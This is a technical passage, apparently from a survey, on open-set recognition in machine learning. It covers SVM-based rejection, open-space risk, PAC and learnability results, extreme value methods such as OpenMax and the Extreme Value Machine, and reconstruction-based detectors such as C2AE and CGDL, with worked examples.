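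Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, noticed that the decision function $f(x)$ of an SVM with an RBF kernel approaches the bias $b$ far from the training data, because every exponential in it shrinks towards zero. Beyond some distance, the SVM therefore rejects everything if $b$ is negative and accepts everything if $b$ is positive. If $b$ is exactly zero, the result depends on the training data.

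When an SVM has a single positive example with a weight of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, the sign of the bias determines whether it accepts a bounded region or the whole space. With a bias of −0.5, the SVM accepts inputs within 0.83 of the example. With −0.01 it accepts them within 2.15, and with +0.01 it accepts the whole space.

An ordinary SVM learns whatever bias suits its training data. Mendes Júnior and colleagues added a term $\lambda b$ to the quantity that training minimises, which pushes the bias down. They tried various values of $\lambda$ on held-out data and discarded any that gave a bias of zero or more. For several known classes, they trained one such SVM per class against all the others and labelled an input "unknown" when every SVM rejected it. They proved that a suitable $\lambda$ exists under mild conditions, but not that a value chosen on held-out data still gives a negative bias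 after retraining on the full training set. In their experiments, it always did.

Ordinary SVMs often already have a negative bias. When an SVM is trained to separate one class from all the rest, the negative examples tend to surround the positive ones and close off the positive region. Mendes Júnior and colleagues found a negative bias in most of the SVMs they trained this way, but in only about half of those they trained on pairs of classes.

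### What a bounded region leaves open

Mendes Júnior and colleagues compared their SVM with eight other methods on 19 datasets, with 3, 6, 9 or 12 known classes. It ranked first on most of their six measures, but two other methods were close behind. One of them, PISVM, can leave its accepted region unbounded, which suggests that the bound was not the main factor in rejecting unknown inputs. This is probably because the unknown inputs in these tests seldom lay far enough from the training data for the bound to matter.

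A bounded region can also be very large. OSNN, a classifier described by Geng and Chen, finds the training example nearest to the input and then the nearest one from a different class. It accepts the input if the first distance is at most a fixed fraction of the second. Far from all the data, the two distances are nearly equal, so OSNN rejects the input. But suppose the fraction is one half, with one class at 0 on a line and the other at 10. OSNN then assigns everything from −10 to 3.3 to the first class. If the second class moves to 100, the first class's region expands to run from −100 to 33, even though the first class has not changed.

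*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) contains a short proof that a neural network's deep features always allow bounded open-space risk. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so if a network combines finitely many bounded operations, its features also stay within fixed limits. A classifier can therefore bound its open-space risk by rejecting every feature vector outside those limits. But no image produces such a vector, so this classifier never rejects anything and would still call the bicycle an automobile.

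A stricter rule would require the labelled space to be not just finite but also mostly outside open space, so that only a small share of it lies in open space. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) still defines open-space risk as this share. However, the share depends on how the designer measures the features. If the truck detector used the logarithm of length, the risk of its unbounded version, for lengths up to 50 metres, would fall from 91% to 76%, although it would label every vehicle the same way.

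The share can also be large in spaces with many dimensions, even when the classifier accepts points only slightly beyond the training data. Suppose the training examples of a class fill a ball in a 128-dimensional feature space, and the classifier accepts a ball whose radius is 1% larger. The extra shell contains 72% of the accepted volume. If the radius is 10% larger, the shell contains more than 99.99%. By this measure, a classifier that leaves a sensible margin for new examples looks nearly as risky as one that accepts a half-space.

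The more basic problem is that open-space risk measures volume rather than probability, and unknown inputs don't spread evenly through feature space. If most of the unknown vehicles on a road are buses between 8 and 10 metres long, an upper limit of 10.5 metres cuts the truck detector's open-space risk to zero but rejects none of those buses. A network can also map pictures of an unknown class right next to those of a known class that resembles it. Those pictures are then not in open space, and no limit on distance will exclude them without also excluding members of the known class. Open-space risk helps explain why a linear classifier fails on inputs unlike its training data, but it does not predict how many unknown inputs a system will accept.

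### A guarantee on errors

Guarantees on errors are usually probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that with high probability over the choice of training data, the error is at most slightly above a stated level. A designer needs some information about unknown inputs to give such a guarantee for them.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, got that information from unlabelled data. They were motivated by surveys of freshwater insects, where scientists have labelled images of the species they care about and a new sample that also contains other species. Nobody has marked which insects in the sample belong to the other species, but the scientists may have a reasonable idea of how many do.

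To estimate the share of unknown inputs that a system accepts, the method needs a clean set of images from known classes only, an unlabeled mixed set, and the share of unknown inputs in the mixed set, $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the mixed set has 1,000 images, so 900 are known and 100 unknown. At some threshold, the system accepts 90% of the clean set and 820 of the mixed images. It should accept about 90% of the 900 known images too, or about 810. The other 10 or so must be unknown, so the system accepts about 10% of unknown inputs. The designer can repeat this calculation at every threshold and choose the most lenient one that accepts few enough unknown inputs.

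The weak point is that small errors become large ones. If chance had raised the number of accepted mixed images from 820 to 830, the estimate would have doubled from 10% to 20%. The rarer the unknown inputs, the worse this gets, as the required number of images in each set shows:

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2}$$

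If the designer picks a threshold at which the classifier accepts an estimated share of at most $q$ of unknown inputs, the true share is at most $q + \epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. To be 95% sure of rejecting at least 90% of unknown inputs, a designer could set all three values to 0.05. Each set must then have about 7,900 images if half of the images in the mixed set are from unknown classes, 315,000 if a tenth are, and 35 million if a hundredth are.

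In practice, far fewer examples are enough. In one simulation with 10,000 examples in each set and 10% unknown, 95 of 100 runs reached a detection rate that the formula would have required about 862,000 examples to guarantee.

The guarantee holds for any rejection score, because a poor score only makes the system reject more known inputs. With a target of rejecting 95% of unknown inputs, the system rejected between 3.6% and 26.9% of known inputs on six datasets of mostly simple measurements, and more on the two image datasets.

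Liu and colleagues also proved that an upper bound on $\alpha$ can replace its exact value, as long as unknown inputs tend to look more unusual than known ones. When they overstated $\alpha$ by up to one percentage point, detection improved by 1 to 5 points, but false alarms rose by 1 to 34 points.

The most demanding assumption is that future unknown inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixed set, although their share of all inputs can change. This may be reasonable for insects from the same streams, but it fails if a new species arrives after the survey. Liu and colleagues also rule out settings where an adversary chooses the inputs. In a follow-up, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), they still wrote that no algorithm had a guarantee under general assumptions.

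### Guarantees from known classes alone

Standard open-set recognition provides no mixed set, so Fang, Lu and colleagues used artificial data instead in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021). They scattered random points over the feature space, estimated which of them lay where known classes have no examples, and trained a classifier to label those points "unknown". They proved that this classifier's error approaches that of the best available classifier at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so quadrupling $n$ roughly halves the gap. Ordinary classification with a complete list of classes has the same rate.

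The result holds only if at least one of the classifiers under consideration separates known from unknown perfectly, everywhere in the space, so known and unknown classes cannot overlap. The scattered points can then be distributed differently from real unknown inputs, because a perfect boundary is right for both. Without such a classifier, the bound has an extra term for the difference between artificial and real unknowns, and more training data does not shrink it. Fang and colleagues listed this case as an open question.

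A working version of the method had the highest F-measure of six methods on four of five standard class splits, including 0.84 on house numbers against 0.78 for the runner-up. These results support the theorem only indirectly, because the working version uses a faster procedure than the proof does to estimate where the known classes lie.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when any method can succeed at what is essentially open-set recognition, which they call OOD detection. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends a 2022 conference paper. They call the task learnable if a single algorithm, trained only on known classes, gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as the data grows. The algorithm must do so at one guaranteed rate for every combination of known and unknown distributions in the setting.

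If known and unknown inputs can overlap, no algorithm can learn the best rule for rejecting unknowns in every case. Suppose automobiles are evenly spread between 4 and 5 metres long, and half of all test inputs are unknown. If the unknown vehicles are all between 4.8 and 5 metres, the best rule rejects that range and is wrong 10% of the time, because it rejects a fifth of the automobiles. If the unknown vehicles are all between 8 and 9 metres, the best rule accepts every automobile and is never wrong. The training data contains only automobiles, so adding more of it wouldn't show which case applies. An algorithm that accepts vehicles between 4.8 and 5 metres is wrong half the time in the first case, and one that rejects them is wrong 10% of the time in the second.

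Fang and colleagues proved that, even when known and unknown classes don't overlap, the task is learnable for classifiers built from fully connected neural networks if and only if the feature space is finite. Intuitively, a large enough sample from a finite space includes nearly every feature vector that the known classes produce, so the classifier can reject the rest. In an infinite space, gaps always remain between the training examples, and an unknown class could lie in any of them.

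The space of digital images is finite but far too large for a training set to cover. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits.

Fang and colleagues also found settings where the task is learnable. When the known classes have a finite number of possible distributions, the condition is that one classifier must come close to the best possible result on the known classes and on every unknown class the setting allows. The two worlds of automobiles fail this condition. It can hold when images of unknown classes differ clearly from those of known classes in both content and style. They concluded that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different methods.

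*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results about learning OOD detection depend on requiring uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every case. These results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker requirement that lets the necessary size vary from case to case. The paper gives algorithms and sample sizes for all the cases that can be learned, but a designer who cannot tell which case applies still won't know how much data is enough.

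## Can extreme value theory tell how far is too far?

A classifier that rejects distant inputs needs a cut-off distance. Open-space risk does not supply one, but the training examples can help set it. If the farthest of 1,000 training trucks lies 4 units from the average truck, an input at 4.1 could plausibly be a truck, but an input at 40 could not. Extreme value theory turns this comparison into a probability.

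### Why the largest distances follow a pattern

Suppose 99.9% of trucks lie within 3 units of the average truck. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen trucks all do is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. More generally, if a share $F(x)$ of distances is at most $x$, the largest of $n$ independent distances is at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^n$.

If 10,000 distances are split into 100 groups of 100, the largest distance overall is also the largest of the 100 group maxima. For large samples, the distribution of the maximum must therefore keep its form when maxima are taken again, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Only three families of distributions do this. The Fisher–Tippett theorem states that if the shifted and rescaled maximum approaches a distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of the three. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015)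 compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which gives a bell curve for averages.

The Gumbel family covers data whose tail falls off about as fast as a bell curve or an exponential. The Fréchet family covers heavier tails, and the reversed Weibull family covers data with an upper limit. Minima mirror maxima, so the smallest of many distances, which cannot fall below zero, typically follows an ordinary Weibull distribution. In a test reported in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), the highest similarities between images had a tail with a definite upper end, as expected of cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1. A Gumbel curve fitted badly because it put some probability above that limit.

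The Weibull distribution gives the probability that a value is at most $d$:

$$W(d) = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}} \quad \text{for } d > \tau$$

The shift $\tau$ is the distance at which the curve starts to rise from zero. The scale $\lambda$ sets how far the curve stretches, and $W$ is 63% at a distance of $\tau + \lambda$ whatever the shape. The shape $\kappa$ sets how abruptly the curve rises. With a shift of 2 and a scale of 1, increasing the shape from 2 to 8 lowers $W$ from 22% to less than 1% at a distance of 2.5 and raises it from 89% to almost 100% at 3.5.

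A curve fitted to truck distances estimates how unusual a distance would be for a truck. Like a threshold set on held-out trucks, it doesn't estimate how many buses the system will accept.

### Calibrating a support vector machine

Scheirer, Jain and Boult's W-SVM (2014) uses Weibull curves to convert an SVM's raw score into a probability. The extreme examples matter most for this conversion because they lie nearest the boundary. For a truck classifier, these are the trucks that score lowest and the other vehicles that score highest.

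The W-SVM trains two SVMs for each class. The first learns from that class alone and gives a membership probability that falls with distance from the class. The W-SVM rejects any input for which this probability is close to zero. The second SVM separates the class from all other known classes. The W-SVM fits one curve to the lowest scores of the class and another to the highest scores of the other classes, then multiplies the two resulting probabilities. For example, if an input scores higher than 90% of the lowest truck scores and 95% of the highest non-truck scores, the product for "truck" is about 0.86. The W-SVM picks the class with the largest product, but labels the input "unknown" if that product is below a threshold.

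*Multi-Class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) introduced a related method, the P<sub>I</sub>-SVM, which models only the positive examples near the boundary.

The calibrated probability still requires a threshold. Rudd and colleagues ran tests on 26 letters, 15 of them known, and followed the W-SVM's protocol by setting the threshold to half the openness of the test. That is about 7% when all 11 unknown letters appear. A deployed system could not use this formula, because nobody knows in advance how many unknown classes will appear.

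### OpenMax, step by step

Bendale and Boult applied these ideas to deep networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016). Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained network and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

In preparation, OpenMax takes only the training images that the network labels correctly and averages their logits within each class. The result is the class's mean activation vector, a list with one number per known class. An image of a hammerhead shark typically also raises the logits of other sharks and large fish, and the mean reflects this pattern. OpenMax then measures how far each of those training images lies from its class mean and fits a Weibull curve to each class's largest distances, using 20 per class in the main experiment.

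For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises only the top $\alpha$ of them. The class at rank $i$ keeps a share $\omega_i$ of its logit:

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha + 1 - i}{\alpha}\, W_i(d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from the image to that class's mean, and $W_i$ is the class's Weibull curve. The fraction in front makes the correction strongest for the top class. Whatever OpenMax removes from the logits becomes the logit of an extra class, "unknown":

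$$\hat{l}_i = \omega_i\, l_i \qquad\qquad \hat{l}_0 = \sum_i (1 - \omega_i)\, l_i$$

Softmax then converts all the revised logits, including the one for "unknown", into probabilities. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

In a version of the earlier vehicle network without the ship class, the bicycle has logits of 4 for automobile, 2 for truck and 1 for airplane. The mean activation vectors in this example are (7, 4, 2) for automobiles and (4, 7, 2) for trucks, and both Weibull curves have a shift of 2, a scale of 1 and a shape of 2. With $\alpha$ = 2, OpenMax leaves the airplane logit unchanged.

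| | Automobile | Truck | Airplane | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Distance from class mean | 3.74 | 5.10 | – | – |
| Weibull probability | 0.95 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Rank factor | 1 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Amount removed | 3.81 | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| Revised logit | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.81 |
| OpenMax probability | 1% | 2% | 2% | 95% |

Softmax alone gave the previous input an automobile probability of 84%. The ordinary car, with logits of 7, 5 and 2, is only 1 unit from the automobile mean, so its automobile logit stays the same. Its truck logit shrinks because the car is far from the truck mean, and its automobile probability therefore rises from 88% to 97%.

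OpenMax also fails to reject the close-up bicycle that MSP and MLS accepted. The bicycle's logits are 8, 4 and 2, so it is exactly as close to the automobile mean as the car is.

### The formula in print and in code

The weight printed in the paper differs from the one above:

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, e^{-\left(\frac{\lVert x-\tau_i \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}}$$

The exponential is one minus the Weibull probability, so it shrinks as distance grows. An image far from a class would therefore keep nearly all its activation for that class. Under this formula, the bicycle keeps 3.90 of its 4 points for automobile and is classified as an automobile with 82% probability, against 2% for "unknown".

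This is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying text describes the weights as based on the Weibull's cumulative probability. *OpenNet*, a program by Hassen and Chan that calls Bendale and Boult's own fitting library, uses the version in the worked example. Its rank factor also differs from the printed one. When $\alpha$ is 2, the top class can lose all of its logit in *OpenNet*, but at most half with the printed factor.

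Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the "unknown" probability makes OpenMax a compact abating probability model, which bounds its open-space risk. Their proof does not deal with negative logits, which can make the code accept an image it should reject. Suppose an image lies far from every class, with logits of 1, −20 and −30. With $\alpha$ = 2, the code moves 1 from the top class and −10 from the second to "unknown", which leaves the top class at 0 and "unknown" at −9. The top class then gets nearly 100% of the probability. This is probably rare with 1,000 classes, where the ten largest logits are usually positive, but it could matter with only a few classes.

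### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult applied OpenMax to AlexNet, an early deep network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from 360 classes that the ImageNet challenge had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 fooling images. Other researchers had generated the fooling images, which AlexNet assigned to a class with near certainty although they looked like nothing in particular to a person.

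OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same logits. MSP came closer to OpenMax, which was right on 3,450 more of the 80,000 images (4.3%) when each method used its best threshold. OpenMax was right on 9,847 more images than the network without rejection. It was still right on only about 48% of the whole test, because AlexNet's closed-set accuracy was only about 57%.

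Part of the gain came from the fooling images, which were much easier to reject than real photographs of unknown classes. An image built to raise the baseball logit lacks the pattern of related logits that real baseballs produce. In one example, softmax gave a fooling image a baseball probability of 100% and OpenMax gave it 0%. Such images rarely occur unless someone makes them, so the overall score is less informative about new kinds of everyday objects.

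Bendale and Boult acknowledged that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one. In an example from the supplement to their paper, OpenMax labelled a subway train, which was not a known class, as a streetcar with a probability of 64%, higher than the 52% from softmax. OpenMax also rejects some images that softmax labels correctly, including a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, that softmax had labelled with a probability of 99.9%.

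### Margins around single points

A single mean describes a class poorly if its members form several groups. Suppose the truck class contains equal numbers of pickups 5.5 metres long and lorries 16 metres long. Their mean length is 10.75 metres, and every training truck is 5.25 metres from it. A classifier that uses a curve fitted to those distances accepts any length between the two, including that of an 11-metre bus. Bendale and Boult suggested using several means per class, so that a baseball class, for example, could cover both a ball on a desk and one in a pitcher's hand.

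The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) of Rudd and colleagues instead fits a curve around every training example. For each one, it finds the closest examples of other known classes and halves their distances, which gives estimates of where the boundary should lie. It fits a Weibull curve to the smallest of these half-distances. The probability that a new input $x$ belongs with training example $x_i$ is then

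$$\Psi_i(x) = e^{-\left(\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}}$$

The EVM scores each class by the highest such probability within it. It returns the class with the highest score, or rejects the input if that score falls below a threshold.

Suppose a training truck is 8.5 metres long and the longest automobiles are between 5.1 and 5.5 metres. The half-distances are then 1.5 to 1.7 metres. With a scale of 1.6 and a shape of 8, a vehicle 1 metre longer or shorter than the truck gets 98%, one 1.6 metres away gets 37%, and one 2 metres away gets less than 1%.

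The curve extends equally far in both directions, although the automobiles provide evidence on only one side. If the only other known class were ships about 100 metres long, the half-distances would be around 46 metres, and the same truck's curve would include a 40-metre aircraft. As with OSNN, the accepted region is bounded, but its size depends on the other known classes.

Many of these curves overlap, so the EVM can discard training examples that others in the same class already cover. On ImageNet it kept between 25% and 29% of the training examples. In the letter test, the W-SVM did slightly better than the EVM, but the EVM stored far fewer examples. On ImageNet features, with up to 200 known classes, the EVM clearly beat Nearest Non-Outlier, which rejects inputs that are too far from the nearest class mean.

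### How much of the data is the tail?

The theorem describes a single maximum from each of many large samples. A class usually has only one sample, so OpenMax and the EVM use a set number of its most extreme values, called the tail. A separate result covers values beyond a high threshold, but it leads to the generalized Pareto distribution, not the Weibull. *EMG Signal Classification Using Reflection Coefficients and Extreme Value Machine* (2021) describes both approaches. Nothing guarantees that the largest distances from a class mean follow a Weibull distribution either, so OpenMax's curve is better understood as a convenient fit than as a consequence of the theorem. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) proposes two classifiers that use the generalized Pareto and generalized extreme value distributions directly.

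The tail size strongly affects what the fitted probability means. In the data released with OpenMax, AlexNet correctly labels 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one class. If the curve closely fits the 20 largest distances, an image in the middle of that tail gets a rejection probability of about 50%, although only 10 of the 1,224 images, or 0.8%, are farther out. With a tail of 50, the 50% point moves inwards to a distance that 2% of the images exceed. A larger tail therefore makes OpenMax stricter. In Bendale and Boult's experiments, OpenMax with tails above 20 rejected more unknown and fooling images, but also so many known ones that the F-measure fell.

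Rudd and colleagues wrote that extreme value theory offers "no principled means of selecting the tail size", and found that most of the variation in the EVM's performance came from this setting. They tuned it by hiding some known classes during training. The best tail size was 75 examples for letters, or 0.5% of the training data, and 33,998 for ImageNet, or about half of the training data.

They defended the larger number by dividing each tail size by the number of features and classes, which gave 0.17 for both datasets. But the letter dataset gives 0.17 only if all 26 letters count as classes. Using the 15 known letters instead gives 0.31. Even if the ratios matched, two datasets would be weak evidence for a rule, and a curve fitted to half the data is no longer a model of extremes.

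Other uses of extreme value theory also require choosing case by case which part of the data to fit. *PRIVET* (2025) detects leaked training data by fitting extreme value curves to nearest-neighbour distances. It used distances between the 0.1% and 1% quantiles for photographs of faces and between the 1% and 20% quantiles for human genomes.

### Fitted tails against plain thresholds

*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenMax and the EVM with plain thresholds on MSP and MLS. It used ResNet-50 networks trained on parts of ImageNet, with three tests of different difficulty. In the easiest, the known classes were dogs and the unknown classes included devices, vehicles and food. In the hardest, known and unknown classes came from the same broad groups.

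The table gives results for networks trained only on known classes, with the correct classification rate (CCR) at several false positive rates (FPR).

| Score | Easy: AUROC | CCR at 10% FPR | CCR at 1% FPR | CCR at 0.1% FPR | Hard: AUROC | CCR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88% | 55% | 32% | 8% | 80% | 54% |
| MLS | 97% | 66% | 50% | 14% | 84% | 52% |
| OpenMax | 92% | 62% | 55% | 28% | 81% | 55% |
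| EVM | 92% | 59% | 31% | 4% | 82% | 52% |

OpenMax was useful in the easy test when few unknown images could be let through. It correctly labelled twice as many dogs as MLS at an FPR of 0.1%, but fewer than MLS at 10%. In the hard test, the four methods were within about three percentage points of each other at an FPR of 10%. In the intermediate test, with dogs known and other four-legged animals unknown, OpenMax correctly labelled 42% of dogs at that FPR, compared with 44% for MSP and 50% for MLS.

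If anything, these comparisons favour the methods that fit tails, because Bisgin and colleagues tuned OpenMax and the EVM separately for each test, using validation images of known classes and of other classes set aside as negatives, while MSP and MLS have nothing to tune. They suggest that the EVM does poorly because the distances between known classes poorly predict where unknown ones will fall. OpenMax uses only distances within each class, so it copes with distant unknowns but has no advantage against unknowns that resemble the known classes.

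The tuned settings also had little to do with extremes. OpenMax did best when the tail held 250 to 1,000 of the about 1,000 to 1,300 training images in each ImageNet class. Bisgin and colleagues also had to multiply the training distances by 1.5 to 2.3 before fitting the curves. They suspect that a network places training images closer to the class mean than it places new images, in which case it would be better to fit the curves to held-back images.

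Their version of OpenMax measured only the angle between feature vectors. Bendale and Boult had warned that this distance does not bound open space, because a point can lie in the same direction as a class mean and still be far away. The results therefore apply more to OpenMax as people use it than to the version with the proof.

*GHOST*, which Boult co-wrote in 2025, fits a bell curve to each feature of each class, using the whole class instead of just the tail. It has no settings to tune. In tests with several ImageNet networks and four collections of unknown images, it improved AUROC, FPR95 and the area under OSCR by statistically significant amounts.

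### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Extreme value methods remain common in engineering, where a designer can add them to an existing classifier without collecting unknown examples. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) closely follows the first half of OpenMax. It averages the features of each known state of an industrial process, fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances from that average, and reports an unknown fault when the rejection probability is too high. *EAGLE* (2026) draws on the theory to find defects in industrial products with language models that also accept images.

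In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identify drones from their radio transmissions with a variant of OpenMax that also trains on generated examples. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) introduced that idea in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*. With 25 types of drone, the 2025 method was 95.1% accurate in closed-set testing and 96.1% in open-set testing.

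*C$^2$T-OpenMax* (2026), which recognises individual WiFi devices, addresses a weakness of the class mean. Unusual training samples can shift the mean, which changes every distance and which samples count as the tail. The method therefore fits its curves to a subset of the correctly classified samples, screened by the classifier's confidence, but still trains the classifier on all of them.

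## Do reconstruction and generated examples help to reject unknown classes?

OpenMax and the EVM measure distances between a classifier's features, which are trained only to tell the known classes apart. If none of the known vehicles have pedals, a vehicle classifier has no reason to learn to detect them, so a bicycle's features can resemble an automobile's. One solution is to train a network to reconstruct or model its whole input, then identify unfamiliar inputs by their features or by how poorly the network reconstructs or models them. Another is to generate artificial examples of unknown classes and train the classifier to reject them.

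### Features that can rebuild the input

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an input $x$ into a short list of numbers and a decoder that turns that list back into an input $\tilde{x}$. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, called the reconstruction error. If the list has only 32 numbers for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the networks must learn regularities that their training pictures share. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the general hope for autoencoders, which is that they will reconstruct abnormal inputs less accurately than normal ones.

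Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, used reconstruction more indirectly. Their method, CROSR, trains one network to classify its input and rebuild it at the same time. The network produces the usual logits $y$ and also a compressed description $z$, which it collects from several layers because details that matter for rejection may vanish in the later ones. CROSR then throws the decoder away. It joins the two lists and measures how far they lie from the average of each class:

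$$d(x, C_i) = \lVert [y, z] - \mu_i \rVert$$

The method then proceeds like OpenMax, with a Weibull curve for each class. A bicycle image may have logits typical of an automobile but still be far from the automobile class if its $z$ is unusual.

CROSR achieved a higher F-measure than OpenMax on an ordinary network in two tests. With handwritten digits as the known classes and characters from other alphabets as the unknown ones, the F-measure rose from 68.0% to 79.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and cropped ImageNet pictures as the unknown ones, it rose from 66.0% to 72.1%. In the second test, a network trained to rebuild images scored 65.5% when OpenMax used only its logits, so the gain came from using $z$ at test time.

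With a stronger network, DenseNet, the same comparison gave 69.6% for ordinary OpenMax, 72.9% with reconstruction during training and 73.3% for full CROSR, so nearly all of the gain here came from training with reconstruction. On another set of unknown photographs, CROSR's lead over ordinary OpenMax was only half a point. CROSR also did worse than ordinary OpenMax at rejecting pure noise among digits (82.6% against 89.0%). The extra features help, but how much depends a lot on the network and the unknown inputs.

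### One attempt for each known class

C2AE (Oza and Patel, 2019) uses reconstruction error as a rejection score. Its decoder reconstructs the input once under each known label, and the method rejects the input if even the best reconstruction is poor.

Training has two stages. Oza and Patel first train an encoder and a classifier in the ordinary way, then freeze both. In the second stage they train a decoder that receives the encoder's features after an adjustment for a label $c$:

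$$z_c = \gamma_c \odot z + \beta_c$$

Two small networks produce the lists $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ from the label, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The decoder has to reproduce the input when the label is correct and produce a picture of another class when it is wrong. The loss weights the correct-label error by 0.9 and the wrong-label error by 0.1.

This second task prepares the model for open-set testing. None of the training labels is right for a bicycle, so its reconstruction under every label should be poor in the same way that reconstructions under wrong labels were in training. The reconstruction errors under correct and wrong labels can also be used to set a threshold without any unknown examples. C2AE fits one extreme value distribution to the highest correct-label errors and another to the lowest wrong-label errors, then picks the threshold with the fewest expected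 mistakes for an assumed share of unknown inputs.

In the four-vehicle example, the classifier labels a lorry as a truck and the bicycle as an automobile. Without using those labels, C2AE makes four reconstructions of each picture. The errors below are invented per-pixel averages, and the threshold is 0.10.

| Picture | As automobile | As truck | As airplane | As ship | Lowest error | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
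| Lorry | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.06 | truck |
| Bicycle | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.16 | unknown |

C2AE reconstructs the lorry closely when given the truck label, so it accepts the picture and returns the classifier's label. For the bicycle, the automobile label gives the lowest reconstruction error, but that error is 0.16, which is above the threshold, so C2AE rejects the picture as unknown.

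C2AE decides whether to accept a picture from its lowest reconstruction error but takes the label from the classifier, so the label may not match the class with the lowest error. If the classifier had mistaken the lorry for an automobile, the lowest error would still be 0.06, under "truck", and C2AE would accept the picture and label it "automobile". *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), which adapts C2AE to recordings of places such as offices and metro stations, checks only the error under the classifier's own label. For the misclassified lorry that error is 0.19, so the output would be "unknown", which is also wrong but probably less harmful.

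Oza and Patel tested the parts of the method on photographs of faces, with 12 known people and up to 5,705 unknown ones. A decoder trained only on correct labels lost accuracy quickly as they added unknown people. Adding the wrong-label task made the F-measure fairly stable, and the fitted curves improved it further. The main practical drawback is speed, since a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 reconstructions per image.

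### A bell curve for each class

*Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2020) adapts the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each input as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of possible descriptions. An ordinary VAE pulls all these distributions towards a single central one, which makes classes harder to tell apart. The paper's method, CGDL, pulls each known class towards a Gaussian with its own centre. It rejects an input if the input's membership in every class is below 0.5, or if its reconstruction error is higher than that of 95% of training images.

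The membership formula is more lenient than it looks. For each of the 32 dimensions, let $u_j$ be the share of the class that lies closer to the class mean than the input does. Membership is then

$$P_k(z) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{32} u_j$$

If an input matches the mean exactly in one dimension, that $u_j$ is zero and membership is 100%, however far the input is from the mean in the other 31. An input that deviates equally in all 32 dimensions must be about 2.3 standard deviations from the mean in each before membership drops to 50%. The accepted region therefore extends to infinity along some directions, much like the slab of the 1-vs-set machine, and only the reconstruction error can reveal unknown inputs there.

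CGDL had a higher F-measure than CROSR on MNIST (83.7% against 80.3%) and a slightly lower one on CIFAR-10 (65.5% against 66.8%). Sun and colleagues' test of the method's components on CIFAR-100, with 15 known classes, is more informative. Rejecting by reconstruction error alone gave the worst results of the seven variants, which included a plain classifier with a threshold on its probabilities. Adding reconstruction error to the bell curves helped only a little.

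### Decoders that rebuild too much

Reconstruction error separates known from unknown classes only if the decoder reconstructs unknown classes poorly, and ordinary autoencoders aren't trained to do that. An autoencoder trained on vehicles such as trucks learns to draw edges, curves, shadows, patches of sky and wheels, which are enough to reconstruct a bicycle fairly well even if the training data had none. An autoencoder that copies its input exactly has zero error on both known and unknown classes. A narrower bottleneck makes the bicycle reconstruction worse, but it also blurs the trucks.

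Reconstruction error also depends on how much detail a picture contains. A plain grey square is easy to reconstruct even if no training picture looked like it, while a lorry in front of a crowded market is hard to reconstruct. A single threshold can therefore accept the square and reject the lorry.

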